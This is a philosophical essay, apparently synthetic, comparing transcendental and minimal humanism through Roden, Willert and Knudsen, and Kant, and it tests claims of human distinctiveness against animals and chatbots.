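# Transcendental and Minimal Humanism: What Can Be Claimed for Human Distinctiveness

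## Two kinds of humanism

In debates about animals, machines and the human future, humanism is the view that human beings differ importantly from everything else. Humanists disagree about how great the difference is. Some hold that human minds are the source of the world's order and meaning, or that human lives have a worth that nothing else can have. Others hold only that humans think and act in ways that animals and machines do not. The disagreement has practical consequences when someone argues that advanced AI would or should take humanity's place, because a reply that works for one kind of humanism may fail for the other.

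The word "humanism" has other meanings, which are best set aside here because none of them is mainly a view about how humans compare with other beings. Historians such as Jacob Burckhardt and J. A. Symonds used it for the revival of classical learning in the Renaissance, as *What is Humanism* (2017) recounts. Nineteenth-century writers also used it for a loose range of non-religious attitudes to life, and the British prime minister W. E. Gladstone used it dismissively for the philosophy of Auguste Comte. In writing about atrocities, it can mean the idea that we treat people more humanely when we fully see them as human, as it does in the essay *Humanism*.

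### Roden's definitions

The philosopher David Roden defined the terms for that comparison in *Posthuman Life* (2014), a book about what might one day descend from human beings and no longer be human. The definitions come from its opening chapter, which also appeared in Hungarian as *Humanizmus, transzhumanizmus és poszthumanizmus* (2018), and they amount to this:

- A philosopher is a humanist if they believe that humans differ importantly from nonhumans and back the belief with a philosophical anthropology, meaning a general account of what human existence is like and how it relates to nonhuman existence.
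- A humanist philosophy is anthropocentric if it gives humans a superlative status, a supreme rank or role that all or most nonhumans lack.

Roden meant both to be rough. They are neutral about religion, so believers and atheists can equally be humanists. They also let a view be humanist without being anthropocentric, and the car example shows how. Humans are the only animals that drive cars, and the only primates without fur. Both statements pick humans out, but neither gives them a privileged place in the order of things. Anyone who wants to get from driving to rank needs a further premise, something like "beings that can drive matter more than beings that cannot", and would have to defend it separately. With driving, the premise looks silly. With reason or language it looks natural enough that people tend to leave it unstated. (Software drives cars now too, and nobody supposes that human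 beings lost any standing on the day it started.)

John Danaher, a sympathetic reader, summarised the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and described humanism as any view that privileges humans over other forms of life, generally because they have some special faculty such as reason, consciousness or humour. This combines Roden's definitions into one, so it excludes the view that humans are importantly different from other forms of life but not above them.

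"Anthropocentrism" also has more than one meaning. In *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, Mylius calls a way of thinking descriptively anthropocentric if it merely starts from humans or takes them as its reference point, and normatively anthropocentric if it privileges them. A cardiologist who studies only human hearts is descriptively anthropocentric, whether or not she thinks humans rank above other animals. Roden's definition is close to the normative sense. In *Anthropocentrism in the Anthropocene*, Willert and Knudsen find the concept ambiguous and use it more broadly than Roden does.

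### Aristotle, Pico, Sartre and Kant

Anthropocentrism comes in degrees, and Aristotle's is mild. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he held that humans alone among living things respond to reason. Reason lets a person set a desire aside and cultivate dispositions such as courage and generosity, so only humans can aim at certain virtues, including friendship. The *Politics* adds a hierarchy in which less rational beings serve the needs of more rational ones. This privileges humans, but other living things still have goods of their own, suited to their natures. Roden cites the philosopher Keekok Lee, who judges this anthropocentrism less aggressive than modern doctrines that make the human subject the source of all value and meaning.

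On the usual reading, the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola claimed more for humans, whose privilege is a freedom given by God. In his *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, God tells the first man that he stands in the middle of the world with no fixed nature, neither heavenly nor earthly, neither mortal nor immortal, so that he can mould himself like a potter into whatever form he prefers.

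Pico probably did not mean the speech this way. Burzelli (2022), in *Specters of Pico*, discusses a book in which the historian Brian Copenhaver dates the reading of the *Oration* as a celebration of human dignity to the twentieth century, when Kantian and existentialist ideas of freedom encouraged it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Giovanni Pico della Mirandola*, Copenhaver (2024) calls it a speech that Pico "did not write about human dignity". According to the same entry, Pico's nephew reported that Pico thought little of the speech, and for three centuries few readers disagreed. The *Oration* still illustrates a possible position, but it is weak evidence that Renaissance thinkers held it.

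Jean-Paul Sartre kept the idea of human freedom but rejected God. In *Existentialism and Humanism*, he argued that a craftsman designs a paper knife or a hammer for a purpose, but if there is no God, nobody designed human beings for one. They exist first and become what they are through what they do. Sartre also distrusted the praise of humanity. As Cano Cabildo (2026) points out in *Hacia un humanismo de mínimos*, he distinguished a humanism that treats man as the highest end, and leads to closed and even totalitarian outlooks, from one that recognises only a human condition which people freely create in history. Sartre is hard to place because he refuses humans a rank but still gives them a large role, since if human lives have no purpose until someone chooses one, their purposes come from human choice.

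Transcendental humanism, which Roden traces to Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century, is the view that humans both represent the world and give it form, meaning and value. On this view, certain abstract features of human life and subjectivity are the source of the world's order, and nobody can reach a deeper order behind them.

Aristotle's horses would still have better and worse lives in a world without people. For a transcendental humanist, as Roden describes the position, it is unclear what "better" would refer to in that world, or even what would make it an ordered world. Critics of humanism more often criticize René Descartes, who distinguished a mind transparent to itself from a world that runs on mechanical laws. Roden thinks Descartes's dualism places fewer human limits on what things can be like than Kant's philosophy does.

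A transcendental condition is something that must hold if anyone is to experience a world at all. The word is easily confused with "transcendent", which describes what lies beyond the world, as God does on most accounts. A transcendental argument starts from something people undeniably do and works back to whatever makes it possible. *Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020), a blog essay on Roden's book, takes its example from Donald Davidson, a philosopher of language who started from the fact that people communicate and asked what must be true for them to do so. One can start in the same way from the fact that people act. Such arguments don't require a soul or a realm above nature. They support a humanism only if one adds that the conditions are distinctively human, and a critic can accept the argument but dispute that addition.

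The French philosopher Luc Ferry uses the phrase differently. In *Man Made God*, he calls his own position "transcendental humanism", meaning a spirituality rooted in human beings instead of the divine, with values for which people would sacrifice themselves. This idea is closer to the transcendent than to anything in Davidson.

### What "minimal humanism" means

Minimal humanism is any view that is humanist by Roden's definition but not anthropocentric. A minimal humanist holds that humans differ from animals and machines in what they can do or how they think, and gives some account of the difference, but does not claim that it gives humans a supreme rank or role. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Dr. David Roden* uses the term "naturalistic or 'anthropological' humanism" for a similar view. Roden's own thesis, that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through technological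 change, is compatible with this kind of humanism but not with the transcendental kind.

The term "minimal humanism" can also refer to an almost opposite view. Cano Cabildo's *humanismo mínimo* is a set of minimum ethical demands for the care and survival of humanity, and it places nothing, including God, nation and progress, above the value of the human person. Cano Cabildo declines to define what a human being is, arguing that definitions such as "rational animal" have served to justify different treatment of people who do not fit them. Cano Cabildo also argues that respect is owed to every living thing, so the high value placed on humans does not excuse mistreating other creatures. A minimal humanist in the sense used here does say what sets humans apart, but gives them no special rank.

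A humanist thinks humans are distinctive in important ways, a transhumanist wants technology to extend the capacities that humanists prize, and a posthumanist rejects the idea that humans belong at the centre. This rejection need not mean dismissing humans. Stefan Herbrechter, in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), resists attempts to put the human back at the centre but still assumes that humans have a special responsibility in a time of ecological crisis.

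Roden criticizes transcendental humanism, and the people he describes need not accept the label. The Gemsbok's *The World According to Headphones* defends Kant against the speculative realists, recent philosophers who accuse him of unduly privileging humans. The essay traces this accusation to a belief that Kant expanded the powers of the human mind and put it in charge.

The label has some support, however. Tolley (2022), in *Humanity in Kant's Transcendental Philosophy*, reports that readers have long taken Kant to give value a human basis. Kant did write that only humans, not other animals or divine beings, can have the feelings involved in judging something beautiful.

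### Four ways for humans to come first

"Human primacy" is as slippery as "humanism". Someone who says that humans come first may mean any of four things:

- Ability: humans can do things that nothing else can, or do them better.
- Moral rank: human lives or interests count for more than those of other beings.
- Authority: humans should have the final say over what happens in the future.
- Source of meaning: purposes and values exist because humans supply them.

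People constantly move from one of these to another, most often from ability to moral rank. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe an older picture in which human intelligence stood at the centre of the cognitive universe, "thus affording it a special philosophical status". The inference from ability to status rests entirely on the word "thus". Klowden and Tao reject this picture. They warn that a status based on what machines cannot yet do turns into a "god of the gaps", supported by an ever-shrinking list of human achievements. They would rather treat human and artificial intelligence as belonging to one category, much as astronomers came to treat the Earth as one planet among many. Yet they also insist that AI development must remain human-centred. This is consistent, because giving up a claim about ability leaves open whose needs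 the technology should serve.

In ordinary moral judgement, people also separate ability from rank. *Humans First* reports six studies with 2,217 participants, most of whom put humans ahead of animals even when the researchers described the animals as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. It made no difference whether the description concerned the particular individuals or what was typical of their species. These results do not settle whether people are right to rank humans first, and applying them to machines would be a guess. Still, they suggest that proving another being more intelligent would not by itself persuade most people that it matters more.

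A philosopher can also tie rank to ability on purpose. *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes from John Rawls, and through him from Kant, the idea that what matters most about us morally is our higher cognitive faculties, namely the capacities to act on moral considerations and to pursue a life in keeping with our deeply held values. Animals without these capacities still have moral claims on us because of their interests. The paper then examines whether an agent that feels nothing could have both capacities and so count as a person. If rank depends on these capacities, humans hold it only while they have them, and they share it with anyone else who does.

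Authority is a separate question. *Human-centred AI* is a design approach in which the machine supports work that humans direct, and *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) applies it to the work of people who compile specialist vocabularies. Someone could accept this arrangement while believing that the machine is better at the job, since people keep authority over many things that others do better. They could also accept it without having any view about what makes a life valuable.

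People often fall back on the claim about meaning once humans seem to have lost their advantage in ability. *SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology* (2025), a manifesto for collaboration between people and AI, grants that AI may excel at processing information but, appealing to Sartre, reserves the role of "meaning-maker and value-definer" for humans. Sartre argued that humans have no purpose fixed in advance and must choose their own. It does not follow that nothing else could ever choose purposes, and the two sides would dispute whether an advanced AI is relevantly like a hammer, whose maker fixes its purpose.

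Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, draws on the same four senses. An argument that AI should inherit the future because it will be more capable infers authority from ability, and it needs further premises to justify that step. A defence of humanity that rests on humans being the source of all meaning needs much stronger premises. The question is which claims of human distinctiveness hold up without a special metaphysical status for humans, and how much of the case for or against handing the future to AI depends on claims that require such a status.

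## How strong a claim of human distinctiveness can be

"Humans can talk and animals can't" sounds like a single claim, but it could be several. It might cover every human being, newborns included, or only the usual case, and one talking parrot might refute it or might not matter. Willert and Knudsen sort claims of human distinctiveness by scope in this way. They also sort them by subject, since some concern what humans can do and others concern moral status. Status then divides again. A moral agent is a being whom others can fittingly praise or blame. A moral patient is a being to whom agents owe concern, so that they can fittingly blame one another for failing to show it. Three scopes and three subjects make nine claims:

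| Scope | Abilities | Moral agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Some abilities are possessed only by human beings." | Only humans are moral agents. | Only humans are moral patients. |
| Strong | "Some abilities are possessed by all human beings and only human beings." | All humans are moral agents, and nothing else is. | All humans are moral patients, and nothing else is. |
| Species-typical | Some abilities belong to "species-typical human beings and not typical instances of other species." | Typical humans are moral agents, and typical members of other species are not. | Typical humans are moral patients, and typical members of other species are not. |

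Willert and Knudsen call all nine claims "anthropocentrism". By Roden's definition, the three ability claims are not anthropocentric, because they do not rank anyone.

### The three ability claims

The weak claim is nearly trivial, because it is true if even one human being has one ability that nothing else has. Willert and Knudsen's examples are constructing mathematical equations, writing books and travelling into space, which some people can do and no other animal can. Language models now write equations and books, but the weak claim still holds because anyone can pick another ability, such as standing for parliament, which no chatbot can do. A claim this easy to defend probably gives humanists little comfort.

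The weak claims about morality are far from trivial, even though they are called "weak" like the claim about abilities. Someone who says that only humans have "some abilities" can choose which abilities to count. But "only humans are moral patients" concerns one fixed property, and it is false if even one dog's suffering matters for the dog's own sake.

The strong ability claim requires an ability that every human has and no nonhuman has. The species-typical claim allows exceptions among both humans and nonhumans. A newborn is not a counterexample, because she has the potential for the ability. Someone with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage, is not one either, because his impairment affects an ability that is normal for his species. Nor would the claim fail if a freak accident made one octopus rational, as long as octopuses in general stayed as they are. Willert and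 Knudsen think this claim comes closest to what traditional humanists meant. That seems right, since Aristotle, for example, would have known that newborns cannot yet reason.

For any given ability, the strong claim implies both of the others, but the weak and species-typical claims do not imply each other. Only humans travel into space, but space travel isn't typical of humans. If one octopus learned to talk, talking would still be typical of humans and not of octopuses, but it would no longer be true that only humans can talk. Willert and Knudsen place the species-typical claim between the other two in strength, which is roughly right as a measure of how much a humanist has to defend, but not as a matter of logical implication. The status claims follow the same pattern.

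All of this depends on what an ability is. Willert and Knudsen hold that an agent has an ability to do something when its trying makes the difference to whether it happens. In their example, a woman called Priyanka can drive a car because she would drive it if she tried, but she cannot lift it because she would not succeed if she tried. The car needs petrol as much as it needs her, but petrol does not have the ability to drive because it cannot try to do anything. Their standard is not very demanding, since they count dogs as able to bite, snails as able to smell lettuce and corporations as able to file lawsuits.

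### Why an ability confers no status by itself

None of the ability claims implies anything about moral status, just as being able to drive cars does not give humans higher moral status. Willert and Knudsen give the example of basic trigonometry, which typical humans can do and typical members of other species cannot. Moral agency might still depend on something else, such as the ability to act on principles that could hold for everyone, and moral patiency might depend on having desires about one's own desires.

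Figdor, in *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, opposes humanists who assign every human the highest moral status on the grounds that human cognition is superior. Ball and Sachs attack the inference from superior cognition to higher moral status. They find the notion of moral superiority dubious and think the obvious ways of repairing the argument commit the "naturalistic fallacy", roughly the mistake of inferring a value from a natural fact. This complaint is fair against anyone who leaves out the premise linking cognition to status, but not against someone who states it.

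The reverse inference, from status to ability, works only if status depends on an ability. Willert and Knudsen mention shoe size as a logically possible alternative basis for status that nobody would believe. Relationships are a more serious candidate. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) hold that moral consideration arises from relationships, and they object that criteria such as rationality and sentience exclude animals, AI and robots. Someone else could instead use this idea to favour humans because of their ties to one another, without crediting them with any special ability.

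A being can also have patiency without agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* explains that the beings who can recognise a moral claim are not the same group as the beings who can suffer a wrong. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that humans differ greatly from other animals in agency, but not correspondingly in patiency. In her view, only humans step back from their desires and ask whether these are good reasons to act. But she argues that animals are owed moral concern too, because much of what we demand that others respect, such as our wish to avoid pain, comes from our animal nature. Some philosophers disagree and say that a being can make moral claims on others only if others can make moral claims on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that this condition would exclude infants and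 young children.

### Conversation as a test

Conversation in a natural language, spoken or signed, is a good test case for the claims because philosophers have long treated it as a mark of the human. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, Descartes thought that a parrot asking for food was responding mechanically, and that only humans speak spontaneously and express thoughts.

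Most adults can hold a conversation, though some with severe aphasia or profound cognitive disabilities cannot. Infants cannot yet, but by the age of three at least 75 percent of children manage two or more back-and-forth exchanges, according to Michigan Medicine's *3-Year-Old Developmental Milestones*. Some researchers credit individual animals with using symbols or even language, but a typical chimpanzee does not converse in English or a sign language.

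Some AI models can pass as human in short text conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk by text with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73 percent of the time. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's work, involving several AI systems, and found that the human judges had identified the human in only 54.58 percent of them, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

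Passing for human is an imperfect measure of conversational ability. ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches patterns and substitutes keywords, fooled Jones and Bergen's judges 23 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, which converses far better, fooled them 21 percent of the time when it had no persona. Still, anyone who has used a current chatbot knows it can keep up its side of a conversation. A critic might object that chatbots never *try* to converse and so lack the ability in Willert and Knudsen's sense, since Willert and Knudsen explain Priyanka's trying partly by what she believes. But their account includes snails and corporations, so it would need a special reason to exclude chatbots. Whether a chatbot means anything by its words is a question about a different ability.

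| Claim about conversation | Adults | Infants | Chimpanzees | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: only humans can do it | Consistent | Consistent, since not every human need do it | Consistent, unless one learns | Refute it |
| Strong: all humans can, and nothing else can | Those who cannot converse refute it | Refute it | Consistent, unless one learns | Refute it |
| Species-typical: typical humans can, and typical members of other species cannot | Consistent | Consistent, since they normally learn | Consistent, even if one learns | Outside its wording |

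The species-typical claim therefore holds up well when humans are compared with animals. Chatbots don't refute it either, but only because it compares humans with other species and a language model is not a species. That technicality doesn't help a humanist who wants to show that conversation sets humans apart.

One could replace "other species" with "other kinds of thing". The claim about conversation is then false if the kind is chatbots, which typically converse, and true if the kind is computer programs, most of which cannot. Biology settles well enough what kind of thing a chimpanzee is, but nothing comparable settles it for a program. It is also unclear what counts as typical behaviour for a model. In Hager and colleagues' data, the human judges were right 68.53 percent of the time when the AI had no persona, but only 39.85 percent of the time when its instructions described an introverted,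 nerdy college student. Potential and impairment, which allow the claim to cover infants and people with aphasia, have no settled meaning for software either. For example, a half-trained network may become an excellent conversationalist if someone finishes training it.

Restricting the claim to living species makes it true but leaves out AI. The safest wording says that typical humans can do something that typical members of a named group cannot. For conversation, this is true if the group is chimpanzees but false if it is current chatbots. Distinguishing humans from both requires another ability or a claim about *how* humans converse.

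### Humans who lack the ability

The argument from marginal cases starts with human beings who lack whatever ability is supposed to set humans apart. The name is unfortunate because it implies that infants and disabled people are marginal members of humanity. *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* prefers "the argument from species overlap", partly because the usual name adds to confusion about what the argument proves. "Species overlap" is also a better description because the argument works with nonhumans who have the ability too.

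Willert and Knudsen direct the argument at the weak and strong ability claims. One infant is enough to refute the strong claim about conversation, and the same reasoning applies to other abilities. Even a newborn must have any ability that all humans share, and other animals can do whatever a newborn can. The argument is less powerful against the weak claim than their summary suggests. One talking octopus would refute the claim that only humans talk, but the weak claim is only that *some* abilities are exclusively human, so a critic would have to go through all of them. The argument does not refute the species-typical claim, which allows for exceptions.

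In animal ethics the argument is usually about moral status. If lacking reason or speech justifies denying animals any direct moral status, it also justifies denying that status to infants, people with senile dementia and people with severe cognitive disabilities. It doesn't justify denying it to these people, so it doesn't justify denying it to animals either. A humanist may want to answer with the species-typical claim that infants and disabled people have this status because they belong to a species whose typical members can reason.

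This answer is much weaker in ethics than it was for abilities. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls it "moral alchemy", because it turns facts about what some individuals can do into rules about how to treat others who can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* discusses his example of cognitively enhanced "Superchimps". If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change, and the ordinary chimpanzees would gain a higher moral status although nothing about them had changed. Defenders of species norms reply that what most members are like doesn't set the norm, so rationality would still be characteristic of humans even if most people lost it. That blocks the Superchimp case, but they then have to say what does set the norm. This is hard to do for chimpanzees, and it would be harder for a line of AI models that engineers keep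 redesigning.

Appealing to the potential to reason does not work either. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army. In any case, some people with severe, permanent impairments never had the potential to reason. A humanist can stop appealing to abilities and say that being human is what counts, as Bernard Williams did in defending partiality towards our own species. That avoids the argument, but it is a different kind of claim and needs its own defence.

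### Whether there is a typical human, and whether anyone has abilities

Proponents of the internal differentiation argument reject the species-typical claim. They say that differences of culture, sex, race, wealth and power divide humanity so deeply that no ability is typical of the species. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti argues that the supposedly universal human is in fact a white, male, urban citizen who speaks a standard language. If the argument succeeds, it also defeats the strong claim, since an ability that everyone has would be typical, but it does not affect the weak claim. The argument is a reasonable warning against mistaking one society's idea of reason for human nature. It has little force against the claim that conversation is typical of humans, because people in every known society talk or sign to each other.

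A more radical objection is that humans never possess abilities on their own. Nobody drives without a car, roads and petrol, and nobody writes a paper without tools and a working gut. The modest form of this interdependence argument says only that people need other things to exercise their abilities. It defeats none of the three ability claims, because Priyanka can have the ability to drive even though she needs a car to do it. Likewise, a chatbot's dependence on data centres and human-written text doesn't show that it lacks abilities, since a child also learns to talk from other people. The radical form would defeat all three claims. The philosopher Karen Barad holds that a whole arrangement of people and things enacts agency, and that no part of the arrangement has it.

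Willert and Knudsen's reply is persuasive. If Priyanka's part in the driving is no different from the petrol's, it is hard to see why anyone should hold her responsible for the toads she runs over. Barad wants to keep human accountability and to criticise imbalances of power, but both seem to require that particular people are able to act.

If individual animals or whole ecosystems matter morally for their own sake, all three patiency claims are false. If any animal is capable of moral agency, the weak and strong agency claims are false too, though how many animals qualify depends partly on what praise and blame require. Barad sometimes seems to extend responsibility to everything. That would make all three agency claims false, but it would require treating even electrons as appropriate targets of blame.

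### Ostensive humanism

Willert and Knudsen still defend a minimal humanism. They notice that critics of anthropocentrism keep making moral demands, such as that we stop wrecking ecosystems and mistreating animals. Nobody expects cattle to end cattle farming, and Kate Soper, whom they quote, remarks that it would make no sense to call on cats to stop killing birds. Nobody blames algae either, although algae have affected the planet more than people have. In practice the critics are addressing human beings, so anyone who rejects every form of anthropocentrism is relying on a human distinctiveness they officially deny.

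Willert and Knudsen call their position *ostensive humanism*. An ostensive definition explains a word by pointing at an example, as when someone points at a tomato to explain "red". Environmental demands pick out humans in much the same way, even though nobody has a complete list of the abilities a being needs to be a suitable target. The position holds that the agent picked out by these demands is "first and foremost human" (a claim about agency) and that some humans have whatever it takes to respond to them (a claim about ability). It does not say that all humans, only humans, or typical humans have what it takes, so none of the counterexamples above applies to it.

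One objection is that addressing humanity as a whole is unfair, because a small minority of people produced most of the world's carbon emissions. Willert and Knudsen reply that they mean responsibility for putting things right, which they distinguish from blame for past harm.

Ostensive humanism is so weak that its claim about human abilities would still be true if every dolphin and chatbot had the same abilities. Roden requires a humanist to give some account of how humans differ from nonhumans. Ostensive humanism deliberately leaves that account open, so by his definition it may not be a humanism.

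AI is a harder case for the agency claim. Willert and Knudsen say that the main addressee of moral demands is human because blaming anyone else would be nonsensical. That is right about cats, but someone can ask a chatbot to stop recommending short flights, and it can discuss the reasons and recommend trains. In that sense, at least, a moral demand can be addressed to it. Whether anyone could fittingly blame it for ignoring the demand depends on what blame requires, which Willert and Knudsen leave open. On one view, a fitting target of blame has to respond to reasons. A system that weighs reasons would then at least be a candidate, and one of their hypothetical examples includes AIs with sapience. On another view, blame is a painful feeling towards bad conduct, and it is fitting when an ideal member of the moral community would feel it. Such a person might feel it towards the chatbot, or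 only towards the company that built it.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which Hager and colleagues cite on people's need to know whether they are talking to a human, places transparency duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems rather than on the systems themselves. This fits ostensive humanism, but many providers are corporations, which Willert and Knudsen themselves count as nonhuman agents. So even before anyone considered addressing demands to AI, "first and foremost human" needed a generous reading, on which a demand made of a firm is really a demand on the people who run it.

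Ostensive humanism holds up as a description of whom people address now, but it gives no reason why this should continue. Willert and Knudsen left the class of moral agents open, so a sufficiently capable AI could join it without proving them wrong. Suppose AI systems ran a country's electricity grid and no engineer could correct them in time. People could still blame the firm that handed over control. But a demand to cut next year's emissions would have to go to something that could act on it, which might no longer be a human being.

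## The claim that the human mind gives the world its order and value

Transcendental humanism holds that human minds give the world its order and value. It claims far more for human beings than any view about who can hold a conversation or whom we can blame. Kant argued for order and value separately, so one argument could fail while the other succeeds.

### Kant's argument about order

The argument about order is in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Scholars still dispute almost every part of it, but a simple version goes like this:

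1. We experience objects and events, and not just a stream of sensations.
2. The senses supply many separate impressions. They do not supply the connections that turn some of those impressions into the experience of a single thing.
3. So anyone who experiences an object has combined impressions, and has done it under rules. Without rules, nobody could tell the order in which things happened from the order in which they happened to notice them.
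4. Nobody could learn the most general rules from experience, because there is no experience of objects until the rules are in use. They must come from the mind. So must space and time, the forms in which we sense things.
5. Therefore everything we can experience obeys these rules and has these forms. The world as we can know it has the order that our minds supply, and we cannot know what things are like apart from it.

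Kant explained the need for rules by comparing a house with a ship. Someone looking at a house can start with the roof or the cellar, and they learn nothing about the house from the order of their impressions. Someone watching a ship drift downstream has to see it upstream first. Only the person watching the ship sees something happen, which means taking the order of impressions to depend on the ship and not on the viewer. For Kant, that already involves the idea of a cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, his more fundamental purpose was to show that we can legitimately apply concepts such as substance and cause to experience, which David Hume had made people doubt.

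The first three steps are plausible, but the claim that the order comes from the mind is questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* reports an objection based on an analogy with lungs. Once we know how lungs work, we can say what air must be like for us to breathe it, but our lungs don't make the air that way. Similarly, experience might be possible only in an orderly world, but the mind might not be what makes the world orderly.

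Kant had a reason for going further. He thought we know in advance that every event we experience will have a cause, and it is hard to see how we could know this about things that have nothing to do with our minds. If our minds impose this causal order, the knowledge is no longer mysterious. But the argument only helps someone who agrees that we have such knowledge.

### Kant's argument about value

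In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant reasoned that the things we want have worth only because somebody wants them. Nails are good for holding up a roof, and a roof is good for keeping people dry. If all worth depended on some further purpose like this, nothing would have worth unconditionally. Rational beings are different because they set the purposes. They can also ask whether a purpose is good, and act on principles they could accept for everyone. Kant concluded that a rational being is an end in itself, which nobody may use merely as a means. He held that beings without reason have only relative worth, and in the passage Roden quotes, he calls them things.

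Tolley separates two parts of what Kant meant by a person. Psychological personality is the ability to be conscious of oneself as the same being through changing circumstances. Moral personality also requires practical reason and makes a being responsible for what it does. In his lectures on anthropology, Kant concluded that animals, which have neither, are things "with which one can do as one likes".

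This argument also has a gap. Even if the chain of purposes stops with the people who set them, it doesn't follow that those people have unconditional worth, since perhaps nothing does. It is also hard to believe that a dog's pain is bad only because of some purpose a person has set. Korsgaard, who otherwise follows Kant, rejects his view of animals.

### From rational beings to human beings

Both arguments are about "us", and neither shows that this means human beings. In ethics Kant was careful about the difference. He repeatedly warned against treating the basic principle of morality as though it held only for humans, and other rational beings could ignore it. Tolley goes through the features that Kant ascribes to human beings and finds that none of them is unique to us:

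| Feature of human beings | Who else has or might have it, according to Kant |
|---|---|
| Reason, autonomy and moral personality | God and any other rational being |
| An understanding that has to combine what it receives | Possible inhabitants of other planets, though not God, who grasps everything at once |
| Life in an animal body | Other animals |
| Sensing things in space | Probably other animals |

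The combined description "rational animal" excludes God and horses, but it still includes any inhabitants of other planets, whose possible existence Kant took seriously from his early writings onwards. Tolley thinks the most likely difference between them and us is the form of our senses, which present what is outside us in space and what goes on inside us in time.

Kant's account is awkward for a humanist because it holds that reason gives a being its worth, and reason is not peculiar to humans. Our way of sensing may distinguish us from other rational animals, but perceiving things in space is not a reason for respect. Similarly, the rules that order experience, such as cause and effect, would belong to any mind that has to combine its impressions, so space and time are the only specifically human contribution to that order. A rational animal with different senses would presumably order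 its experience differently, and Kant gives no reason to rank our order higher.

Tolley also doubts that Kant meant to build his philosophy on the concept of a human being. Kant gave elaborate derivations for the concepts of space, time, substance and cause, but never for this one. He also doubted that the study of human beings could be a proper science. In the *Critique*, Kant turns to the human being only late, in a discussion of freedom and natural causes, and he later described "What is a human being?" as the question that unites the rest of philosophy. On this reading, Kant was working toward an account of humanity, and Roden's label fits many of Kant's readers better than Kant himself.

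### What a Kantian could say about machines

If reason gives a being its worth, a machine that really had reason would be an end in itself. Humans would keep their status and the machine would share it. One of Kant's remarks about self-consciousness makes this easier to accept. He wrote that when I am aware of myself thinking, I am aware only of an "I or he or it (the thing) which thinks", and I cannot learn from this what kind of thing is thinking.

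A Kantian could answer that a machine only does what its construction and history make it do. Kant held that if the cause of an action lies in the past, the action is not within the agent's control. But he thought this was also true of human actions considered as events in nature. He called us free because we are aware of our own reasoning in a way that doesn't come through the senses, and nobody has that awareness of someone else's reasoning. We credit other people with reason because of what they say and do, and because they are the same kind of being as we are. A machine could meet the first ground but not the second. That is a fair reason for caution, particularly with a system that has learned to talk by imitating people, but it does not prove that the machine lacks reason.

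A more promising answer is that the machine has no purposes of its own. It might be brilliant at working out how to reach a goal without ever assessing whether the goal is worth reaching. Kant would then have grounds to deny that it has practical reason, and so that it is responsible for anything. But this depends on the machine, and engineers could build one with purposes of its own. Daryl Wennemann's *Posthuman Personhood*, discussed in Roden's *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), takes the Kantian view to imply that robots and computers with strange bodies and habits could be persons, provided they could respond to reasons and belong to a moral community.

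### Husserl and Heidegger on lived experience

In the twentieth century, Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger kept Kant's idea that science rests on something it doesn't explain, and looked for that foundation in lived experience. Their method, phenomenology, is to describe experience as it is for the person who has it. Husserl asked philosophers to set aside the everyday belief that things exist independently of us, and to examine how things come to seem independent. We never see all of a table at once, for instance, but we expect to see its other sides if we walk around it. For Husserl, a physical thing is what stays the same through an endless series of such experiences, our own and other people's.

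Thompson (2014), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism*, explains how this became a claim about science. Husserl argued that science presupposes a "life-world", a shared everyday understanding. Before a physicist can test a theory, she must be able to read a dial and trust that her colleague sees the same dial. Heidegger used the word "world" for the everyday setting in which things make sense to us, rather than for everything that exists. Nature is inside the world in this sense, because we encounter nature only where things already make sense.

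The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe uses these ideas to argue that science cannot replace phenomenology. In his view, science describes what is the case, but to understand that something is the case, we need a sense of what might not have been, and that sense comes from experience. Thompson notes that one could question whether science deals only with what is the case. The doubt seems justified, since physicists constantly work out what would happen in situations that never arise.

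Even if Ratcliffe is right, it does not follow that nature depends on us for its existence. Koo (2007), in *The Possibility of Philosophical Anthropology*, emphasizes that language and understanding reveal things rather than create them. On this reading, humans are a source of intelligibility, which is a large role but much smaller than being the source of the world's order.

### Roden's "dark phenomenology"

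Kant could argue that some hidden process must take place in the mind. But Husserl wanted to find the structure of experience by attending to it, so his method requires that attention can reveal this structure. Roden objects in *Nature's Dark Domain* that much of it can't be found this way. He calls a feature of experience "dark" if having the experience gives us no understanding of what that feature is like.

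Some of his evidence comes from experiments on perception. Listeners can distinguish more than a thousand differences in frequency, but even trained musicians can identify far fewer musical intervals, and they often overlook mistunings about as large as the smallest difference people can detect. People can distinguish roughly ten million colours but have about thirty words for them. They notice very fine differences between two samples seen together, but cannot reliably sort the same samples seen one after another. So we experience shades that we cannot recognise again, which makes them hard to describe accurately.

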